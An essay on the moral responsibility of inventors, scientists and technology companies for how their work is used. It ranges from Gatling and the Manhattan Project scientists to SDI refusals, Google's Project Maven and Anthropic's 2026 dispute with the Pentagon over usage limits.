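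Interviews like these are good evidence of how some engineers reason, but not of how many reason this way. The researchers found the 27 people through public email addresses, personal contacts, referrals and paid services, and interviewed them before ChatGPT appeared. All but one identified as men. The interviews also do not prove that the engineers were wrong about how little they could do, since some of them had little control over later uses. The translation engineer had more control than he suggested, because he could have examined the framework before using it or chosen a different one. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* reviews the wider literature and lists four common barriers to responsible work on AI: modularity, a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and the culture of organisations.

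### Warning signs

People often have good reasons to delegate, since someone else may know more or have more time. But an arrangement deserves a closer look if:

- everyone involved says that preventing the harm is someone else's job, and nobody has checked whether that person agrees
- the intermediary has no real choice, like the firm whose contract fixed the price of the drug
- the instructions set a target but not the means, and the obvious means is something nobody would put in writing
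- the people who assess the risks never meet the customers, and the people who do meet them have no part in the assessment
- the main reason for using an intermediary is that acting directly would look bad
- the maker takes credit for good uses that reached the public through the same intermediaries

It also helps to compare the indirect route with the direct one, as the people in Cambridge did. Suppose the drone company would never sell its camera to a certain secret police force, but does sell it to a dealer who it knows supplies that force. The managers could write down both sales side by side, each ending with the arrest of the same protester. If the dealer makes his own checks and sometimes refuses to sell to the police, selling through him is different from selling to them directly. If he only passes the cameras on, the managers should judge the sale as though they had made it to the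 police themselves.

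## Inventors and bomb scientists who left the decision to others

The easiest choice for makers is to let others decide how their work is used, and many have done so. Some later explained why in letters and interviews, so we can compare what they expected with what happened.

### Deadlier weapons and the hope of peace

Richard Gatling, who patented an early machine gun during the American Civil War, said he had invented it to save lives. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling and His Gun* quotes an 1877 letter in which he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and the wounded, sick and dead come home. Most of the dead had died of illness rather than in battle. He thought that if a gun let one man do the work of a hundred, armies could be much smaller and fewer men would be exposed to battle or disease.

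His reasoning assumes that a general wants a fixed amount of firepower, so one who needs the fire of 10,000 riflemen could send 100 men with Gatling guns instead. But he could also send 10,000 men with many guns, especially if his enemy has them too. The European armies of 1914 had both machine guns and millions of soldiers.

Gatling's company did not leave the gun's uses entirely to its customers either. After the American railway strikes of 1877, it wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, suggesting that he arm himself before the next riots. According to a transcription on a blog, Harry's Place's *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013), the company promised that one gun could clear a street or track and keep it clear. If the transcription is accurate, the company was offering the gun for use on crowds in the same year that its inventor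 described it as a way to keep men out of battle.

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in an 1890 letter that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because nations would give up fighting once two armies could destroy each other in a second. Andrews, who quotes the letter on History.com, thinks Nobel showed little remorse about his work in armaments.

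Nobel's will, signed in November 1895, still set aside a fifth of the income from his fortune for a peace prize, as his relative Peter Nobel (2001) discusses in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*. The prize was for work towards fellowship among nations, smaller standing armies and the promotion of peace congresses. Nobel had teased Suttner about such congresses some five years earlier. History Today's *How the Nobel Peace Prize Lost its Way* argues that by the time he signed the will, he had concluded that peace required global disarmament under global law.

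The great powers have avoided all-out war with one another since 1945. A defender of Nobel could credit nuclear weapons and say he was eventually right about deterrence, though only after two world wars and with a weapon far more destructive than anything he made.

### Disclaimer, regret and repair

Louis Fieser, a Harvard chemist, developed napalm, a jellied petrol, for the US military in 1942. American forces firebombed Japanese cities with it in 1945 and used it again in Korea and Vietnam. When protests against napalm grew in the late 1960s, Fieser told *Time* magazine that he had no right to judge its morality just because he had invented it. He told another reporter that making a munition was different from using it, and that nobody could blame the maker of the rifle that killed President Kennedy. In *Napalm, Birthed in Harvard's Basement* (2023), Doan-Nguyen asked whether the blame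 belongs to the scientists, to the university that supported them, or only to the people who authorised the weapon's use.

Fieser was right that inventing napalm gave him no special authority to judge it, but he had as much right to judge it as anyone else. His comparison with the rifle is also weak, because the rifle's makers did not know who would buy it or why. Fieser was working for an army at war, which in 1943 built copies of German and Japanese houses in the Utah desert to test how well its fire bombs burned them. He could fairly say that he had not foreseen napalm's use in Vietnam. But to defend its use on Japanese cities, he needed to argue that burning them was justified, instead of saying that the decision was someone else's.

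Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the Soviet AK-47 rifle, also said for years that he slept well and that politicians were to blame for failing to reach agreements. But in 2012, aged 92, he wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church about his unbearable "spiritual pain" and asked whether he, a Christian, was to blame for the deaths of people killed with his rifle. The newspaper *Izvestia* published the letter in January 2014, shortly after he died. A Church spokesman replied that the Church supports those who make weapons to protect their country.

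Kalashnikov's disclaimer of responsibility and his later statement of regret do not necessarily contradict each other, because the first is about who is responsible and the second is about how he felt about having taken part. A maker can also try to repair the harm, whether or not she feels regret or accepts blame. Nobel paid for a peace prize although he apparently regretted little. Kalashnikov regretted a great deal, but by then he was too old to do much about the harm.

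Of the people discussed here, Arthur Galston was probably the least responsible for the harm that followed from his work, but he did the most about it. As a graduate student in the early 1940s, he found that a chemical made soybeans flower sooner and that a larger dose made their leaves fall off. Military researchers continued this line of work, which eventually led to Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam, although it contained different chemicals from his. From the mid-1960s, Galston and other scientists campaigned against the spraying. The US military stopped using Agent Orange in 1970, after laboratory tests linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in animals. The tests probably mattered more than any one campaigner, but scientists had to make officials pay attention to them. Galston later wrote that he had once thought scientists could avoid trouble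 by staying away from harmful projects, but had come to think that almost any discovery could be used for harm and that scientists should therefore stay involved to the end.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it. By calling it an excuse, he seemed to admit that it did little to absolve him. His warnings since then are an attempt to make amends, but they can succeed only if governments and companies act on them.

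### Luck and hindsight

Kalashnikov won a Soviet design competition against several other engineers. His rivals also tried to give the army the best rifle they could, but people rarely ask whether they were to blame for millions of deaths.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this puzzle famous in 1976 under the name "moral luck". People think they should blame someone only for what she controls, yet they also blame her more when things happen to turn out badly. In Nagel's example, two drivers are equally careless, but a child runs in front of only one of them. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that no bystander would feel. People would think less of him if he did not feel it.

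If blame depends on what people chose and knew, Kalashnikov deserves no more of it than rival engineers whose designs the army rejected. But luck can still affect what a maker should do next. Kalashnikov was world-famous, so a plea from him to control the trade in rifles would have had more influence than one from a rival.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what an inventor could have foreseen. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told about a particular outcome rated it more likely than those he told no outcome, and seemed unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who judges Gatling after seeing films of the Somme probably overestimates what he could have predicted in 1861. That is another reason to judge foresight by what well-informed people were writing beforehand.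 The atomic scientists of 1945 are especially useful here because they argued about the bomb in writing before anyone had used it.

### What the Chicago scientists asked for

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany would not, but nearly everyone else was still at work when Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff the next day. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a reply on 11 June.

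Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries. They thought they could no longer do so, because their own discovery was far more dangerous than earlier ones and hardly anyone else knew about it. They did not claim to be experts on policy, but described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of humanity.

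Franck and colleagues predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. They thought secrecy would not delay an arms race for long, since Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then still use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If international control looked hopeless, they thought it might be better to put off even a demonstration, so that other countries would start building their own bombs later.

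The Franck Report of June 1945 was good at forecasting where it drew on knowledge of physics and engineering. It predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report was less convincing about politics. It warned that without an international agreement, the United States might have to scatter its people and factories so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking, but the country never seriously tried to do this.

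Franck and colleagues wanted the country's highest political leaders, rather than the military, to make the decision as a matter of long-term policy, and they wanted other nations to share the responsibility. They still left the decision to others and did not ask for a veto, but they had reasons for choosing who should make it.

### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Interim Committee had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos where scientists designed the bomb. On 16 June they answered a request for advice on its first use with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted an attack that would save American lives. The four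 sided with the second group, writing that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it.

The four physicists wrote in their last paragraph that they had no claim to special competence in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. That was probably true, but they had just given advice on those problems. Physicists could judge how bright a demonstration would be and whether the bomb might fail, but whether a demonstration would persuade the Japanese government to surrender was a question about Japanese politics. Their answer to it helped rule out a demonstration, the main alternative to military use. According to a history by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June.

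In the panel's defense, Stimson had asked for its advice, and it told him that others disagreed. CERN Courier describes Compton and Oppenheimer as mediators between their colleagues and politicians who wanted the advantage of having the bomb to themselves. But a panel that knew the limits of its competence could have said that it didn't know how Japan would react and suggested asking someone who did.

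### The poll, the petition and Teller's refusal

In July, Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. Daniels counted 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the groups he polled (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| What the scientists preferred | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
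| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both supporters and opponents of the bombing could cite the poll. Sixty-one per cent chose one of the two options that began with military action in Japan, but 85 per cent wanted something other than the most effective military use. The most popular option included a "military demonstration", a term left undefined that could have meant an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base or the destruction of a city. Compton passed the result on and commented that he also preferred the most popular option, so the poll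 did little to challenge the existing plans.

The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, tried a petition. Fifty-nine people signed a stronger first version in early July, but he never submitted it. In his covering note, *Szilard Petition, cover letter* (1945), he compared scientists who stayed silent with Germans who had not spoken out against the Nazis. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 70 signatures, including his own. In it, Szilard asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Like Franck's group, Szilard accepted that the decision was the President's.

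Szilard also asked Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, for help. Teller declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He argued that the accident of having built the bomb should not give its makers a say in how it was used. That responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, which could happen only if they knew the facts. He added that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince them that another war would be fatal.

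Teller held that responsibility could pass to the American people only if they knew the facts, and in July 1945 they did not know the bomb existed. A scientist who stayed silent then was leaving the decision to Stimson and the generals. Teller expected the army to lift the secrecy when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the first attack. His argument was a good reason to publish the facts before the next decision, but it could not show that the people had made the decision about the first attack.

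Decades later, Teller gave a different account. He told an interviewer, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping by saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about it, and that he was ashamed of having given in. Hindsight may have shaped this story, since Teller did not mention Oppenheimer in his letter and the two men had fallen out badly by the time of the interview. If it is true, Oppenheimer was discouraging a petition only weeks after he had signed the Panel's advice to use the bomb. Scientists who say they have no special competence in politics should hold to that even when the government welcomes their advice.

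### What reached the President

Very little of this argument reached Truman. Franck took his report to Washington in person but was falsely told that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton sent the report on with a critical note, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read it. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes a memorandum from 26 June in which Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, summarised the report's main arguments for him. The Interim Committee had confirmed its recommendation five days earlier. Military censors also inked out parts of every copy of the report.

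Szilard gave his petition to Compton, who passed it to an army officer, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves disliked Szilard and was then looking for evidence against him, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* documents. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves kept the petition until August. Truman was on his way to Europe and never saw it. At Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites, the military stopped people from circulating the petition. Officials later sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important", apparently to help them retaliate.

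The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a military base when he approved the bombing. *What You May Not Know About Truman* traces the mistake to Stimson's efforts to keep Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. Truman supported Stimson and seems to have thought he was choosing a base over a city. He learned that Hiroshima was a city two days after the attack, and had no warning of the second bomb, which fell on Nagasaki the next day. The day after that, he ordered the atomic bombing to stop and told his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

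The main evidence is Truman's diary from July 1945, where he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". In the interview *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas, 2026), Wellerstein adds that he has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order to strike. He accepts that the records are incomplete and calls his account an interpretation. Other historians have suggested that Truman was deceiving himself, or that he made a real choice between diplomacy and force. But several scientists could have corrected Truman's description of the target, because Burr's documents show that scientists and officers had met in May to choose targets and had looked for large urban areas more than three miles across.

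### Judging the recipient

The scientists who trusted the government to decide were relying on the fourth premise of the handover defence, that some institution governs the use. The events of 1945 suggest that, as well as existing, such an institution needs members who know what the makers know about the technology and its likely effects, are independent enough to say no, and have time to consider the alternatives before events or earlier plans settle the matter.

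| Who received the decision | Information | Independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee | Good on the bomb, weaker on how Japan might react | Weak | A few weeks |
| Truman | Probably poor on the target and the second bomb | Full authority, but he relied on the project's leaders for facts | About 15 weeks from his first full briefing to Hiroshima |
| American public | None | Not applicable | None |

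The Interim Committee was not very independent, because so many of the people involved had helped build the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the project for years, and all four of the committee's scientific advisers worked on the bomb. The committee also heard from executives of companies that had built the project's factories. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy, came to disagree with the plan and proposed warning Japan in advance, but the plan did not change.

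Defenders of the decision can make the serious point that delay would have cost lives, since people were dying across Asia every week. But the planned American invasion of Japan was not due to begin until 1 November, so Truman could have spent a few days finding out what kind of place Hiroshima was. More information might not have changed the outcome, since Stimson knew that Hiroshima was a city and still went ahead. The test shows only whether a maker was entitled to rely on someone else's judgement, and a well-informed, independent official can still make a terrible decision.

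The scientists could have asked these questions much earlier. Franck's group started work only after the committee had made its recommendation, about three years into the project. The people who received the inventors' creations would also have done badly on the test. Many armies and militias that received Kalashnikov's rifle knew a lot about what it did, but nobody independent decided whether they should have it.

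### The campaign for civilian control

On 2 November 1945, two weeks after he stepped down as director, Oppenheimer spoke to an association of Los Alamos scientists. In the speech, which the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he gave several reasons for having built the bomb, including fear of the enemy and curiosity, but said the real reason was that it was "an organic necessity". He said a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give humanity the greatest possible power to control the world according to its own values.

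The bomb is a bad example of that ideal, because the scientists had handed it to one country's army in secret. Oppenheimer partly recognised this. He called secrecy a threat to the foundations of science and complained that the American government was claiming sole responsibility for atomic weapons, although Americans were only 140 million of the world's two billion people. He proposed an international commission to develop atomic energy, exchanges of scientists between countries, and a ban on making bombs. He also criticised colleagues who wanted to give the bombs to the United Nations and return to physics. He ended by reminding his audience that scientists are human beings too, with moral ties to everyone else. A few years later, Time's *Expiation* quoted him on the "legacy of concern" that the war had left among physicists.

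Other scientists were already trying to change who would control the bomb. The War Department supported the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers help run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first backed it. Many younger scientists did not. They formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, went to Washington, and explained the physics to politicians and journalists. Szilard testified to Congress. The bill stalled, and Truman signed a rival bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

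The Act gave a commission of five civilians control of the bombs and of the factories and materials for making them. A committee of Congress supervised the commission, and a committee of scientists advised it. The military got a liaison committee as a compromise, and the President could still order the commission to hand over weapons. The scientists kept no power to decide when to use the bomb, but they had helped to give control of it to a body that was better informed and more independent of the army. They did this in peacetime, when there was time to argue.

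The new law kept the bombs in civilian custody, so the military had to ask Truman for them. When military leaders pressed him to hand them over in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused. Wellerstein recounts that Truman told them the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Truman's horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably mattered as much as the law did.

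The Act did much less to inform the public, so Teller's condition that the people should know the facts was at best half met. The Act made information about the design of atomic weapons secret as soon as it existed, whoever discovered it, and restricted what the government could share even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

In October 1949 the scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than an atomic bomb. This time the scientists' objections reached the President through official channels. Truman approved the programme in January 1950, after a final meeting of about seven minutes. Scientists who disagreed could accept his decision, argue against it in public as far as secrecy allowed, or refuse to work on the bomb.

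## Refusing, leaving or setting conditions

Before anyone had tested the atomic bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat refused to continue working on it. Rotblat, a Pole who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day fighting Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home.

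The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat could easily disprove it, because the agents had invented conversations and dated them. But he had broken a security rule on trips to Santa Fe, and the chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving Los Alamos. He and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. On the train to New York, he lost a box with all his research notes and letters. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944 and spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of nuclear physics.

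In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and his colleagues could hardly follow his example when they did not know why he had left. He had more influence later, when he could speak freely. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discuss arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

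The mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused a request from a researcher at an aircraft company for a paper on controlled missiles that Wiener had written for the government during the war. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) replied that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, which was an exaggeration, since armies also use them to shoot down aircraft. He also wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

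Wiener admitted that withholding the old paper was a formality, because it belonged to a government body that could supply a copy. He was glad it was out of print only because the request gave him a chance to raise the issue, and he sent his letter to other scientists. He also cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. The cancellation made national news, according to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), published in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. That was fair as far as the missiles were concerned, but the promise about future work was a more serious restriction. It was also hard to keep, since a mathematician often cannot tell which of his results a weapons designer will want.

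### Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. In 1985 the SDI office invited nine scientists to advise on the computers that would run the battle, for $1,000 a day each. One of them, the computer scientist David Parnas, made up his mind after the first meeting and resigned on 28 June (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

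Parnas had worked on the software of a Navy attack aircraft and did not object to weapons as such. In eight short essays he sent with his resignation, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could ever trust the missile-defence software. Programmers make software reliable by using it under real conditions and repairing the faults they find. This software would get its first realistic test in a nuclear war, against decoys its programmers had never seen, and the fighting might be over in half an hour. Commander James Offutt of the SDI office answered that a research programme was meant to find better methods, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

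Parnas told Offutt that he would certainly find other experts who disagreed. The office could replace Parnas on the panel, but it could not easily answer an experienced weapons programmer who said publicly that the system would not work. In December he repeated that claim to a congressional committee. He expected to lose all his military contracts, but in the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) he said that this had not happened. By then he no longer wanted contracts from the US military.

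In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The signers thought the programme dangerous and did not want their universities' names used to sell it to Congress. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Nadis (1988), in *After the Boycott*, gives later totals of more than 7,000 signers in the United States and more than 12,000 worldwide. The American signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

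Signing the pledge was a greater sacrifice for some people than for others. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, stopped working on optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it. Donald Hicks, a Pentagon official, had told senators that he did not much want to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had little control over who paid for their work, so a pledge might have meant promising to resign. Their organisers instead wrote a letter of concern to Congress, which more than 2,100 people signed.

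Some opponents of SDI disliked the pledge. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the concern about the programme but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. A poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, commissioned by the Union of Concerned Scientists, also suggests that the pledge went further than many of them wanted. Sixty-two per cent opposed deploying a missile defence, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on one, so at least 39 per cent held both views.

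An SDI spokesman said in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". But a year earlier the programme's director, General James Abrahamson, had complained that opponents were signing up many people he would have liked on his side. The budget figures in Physics Today's *SDI*, from January 1987, don't fully fit either statement.

| Fiscal year | Reagan's request | What Congress approved | Share approved |
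|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 65% |

Congress cut the SDI funding requests more deeply each year, yet spending more than doubled. The physicists probably slowed the programme's growth, but nobody can say by how much. Congress was also worried about the budget and an arms control treaty, and it had technical reports criticising the programme from scientists who had not joined the boycott. One congressional aide told Nadis that he could not separate the boycott's effect from the rest, "but it all adds up". According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, the Pentagon's own specialists had also returned SDI to laboratory research by 1988.

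### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

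The employees got much of what they asked for. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Pichai then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

The Pentagon continued the project without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over a leading part of the work, and its Maven Smart System is now in military use. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (2026) cites an NBC investigation that found the system was playing a role in attacks on Iran. The employees had kept Google out of the project for several years, but there is little sign that they delayed the work.

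The policy that employees had won at Google did not last either. Google had written the policy and was free to change it, and in February 2025 it dropped the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

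In April 2026 Google announced an agreement to supply AI for classified military work, and on 1 May the Pentagon listed it among eight companies with such agreements. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, the military may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. About 600 employees reportedly opposed the deal, and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner resigned over it (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*).

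Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about its contract to supply Israel's military. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work, using up sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her letter to colleagues, in which she wrote that there might be a world where AI helped to clean up power grids and protect ecosystems, "but it's not this world".

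Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, because she thought people should know the facts and did not regard stating them as criticism. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had left DeepMind earlier that month, and the BBC found others who had resigned or were about to. Google kept the agreement and said that it reviews all its public-sector contracts by a consistent process and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns.

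Kirsch's objection is the most useful for other makers. He said Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with Google's AI, and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using it. If he is right, the limits on surveillance and weapons depend almost entirely on the Pentagon's good faith, because Google could not tell when the Pentagon had broken them.

### Anthropic's conditions

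Anthropic accepted military work. The NBC investigation named Anthropic's Claude model alongside Maven in its account of the attacks on Iran. But Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company would not relax them when the Pentagon asked. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, stopped buying Claude and barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

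Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In September 2026 it lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted the government's argument that it could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed, during a military operation abroad, about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in it.

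The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority thought this covered Anthropic, which is a surprising description of a supplier that stated its limits openly and put them in the contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling would give the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

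In August, a federal court in California had already ruled for Anthropic in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. Katsas and his colleague rejected a similar claim because they thought the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to its support for regulating AI. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The panel's ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

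### Whether elected governments should decide

Many people think that Anthropic had no right to set such conditions. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own terms, the armed forces would have to satisfy each supplier's board as well as Congress, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for lawyers to interpret a clause.

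The last point seems right to me as a demand on any supplier. A company that sets conditions should make them clear enough to settle hard cases before delivery.

Bronowski's distinction between refusing and overruling answers much of the remaining objection, because Anthropic refused openly and the Pentagon could buy from eight other companies. Selling a model with disclosed limits is more like selling a lorry with a speed limiter than like sabotage. This answer would be weaker if Anthropic were the only possible supplier.

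The appeal to elected government also assumes that elected officials have set the limits. A contract for "any lawful government purpose" is only as protective as the law, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a weaker reason to let companies set the limits indefinitely. Punishing a company for asking for limits is still unjustified. The government can decline a supplier's terms and buy from another, whereas a wider ban discourages other suppliers from voicing their doubts.

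### What the refusals changed

| Who refused | What happened to the work | What happened to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Continued | No change |
| Wiener, 1947 | Continued | No change |
| Parnas and the SDI signers, from 1985 | Continued, probably more slowly | Congress cut the requests more deeply |
| Google employees, 2018 | Moved to other companies | Google ruled out weapons until 2025 |
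| Google employees, 2026 | Continued at Google | No change by late October |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Other companies have agreements | The Pentagon barred Claude; the courts disagree |

None of these refusals stopped the work, but Nadis thinks one in West Germany did. In 1957, 18 prominent scientists there publicly refused to take part in a proposed atomic bomb project. He probably gives them too much credit, since West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. But a joint refusal would probably work best in a small country with few nuclear physicists, because it is less likely to find willing replacements.

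Although thousands of others could have replaced them, the SDI scientists achieved something because Congress controlled the money and wanted to know whether the system would work. Their technical objection could persuade people who had no moral qualms about weapons, but someone who refuses only because a system will fail has no objection left once engineers fix it. The Cornell engineer Andy Ruina pointed out to Nadis that plenty of weapons do work, which he thought was "all the more reason not to work on them".

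Staying can succeed too. In 1971 the Navy asked Parnas to review a new computer, and he found the design inept. Over several years, he and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory persuaded senior officers that the project was a waste of money. He had an advantage that Liguori lacked, since the officers did not want to waste money either. An employee who objects to the employer's purpose has much less common ground to appeal to.

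### Before staying, bargaining or leaving

Suppose the engineer with the drone-camera contract learns that the company is negotiating with a secret police force. She should first work out which fact would make her leave, and write it down with a date. Rotblat joined for one reason and left when it no longer applied. When he asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work and meant to discuss its use after the test. Others put the matter off until Japan surrendered. Each delay was easy to justify, but the bombs had already been dropped by the time Japan surrendered.

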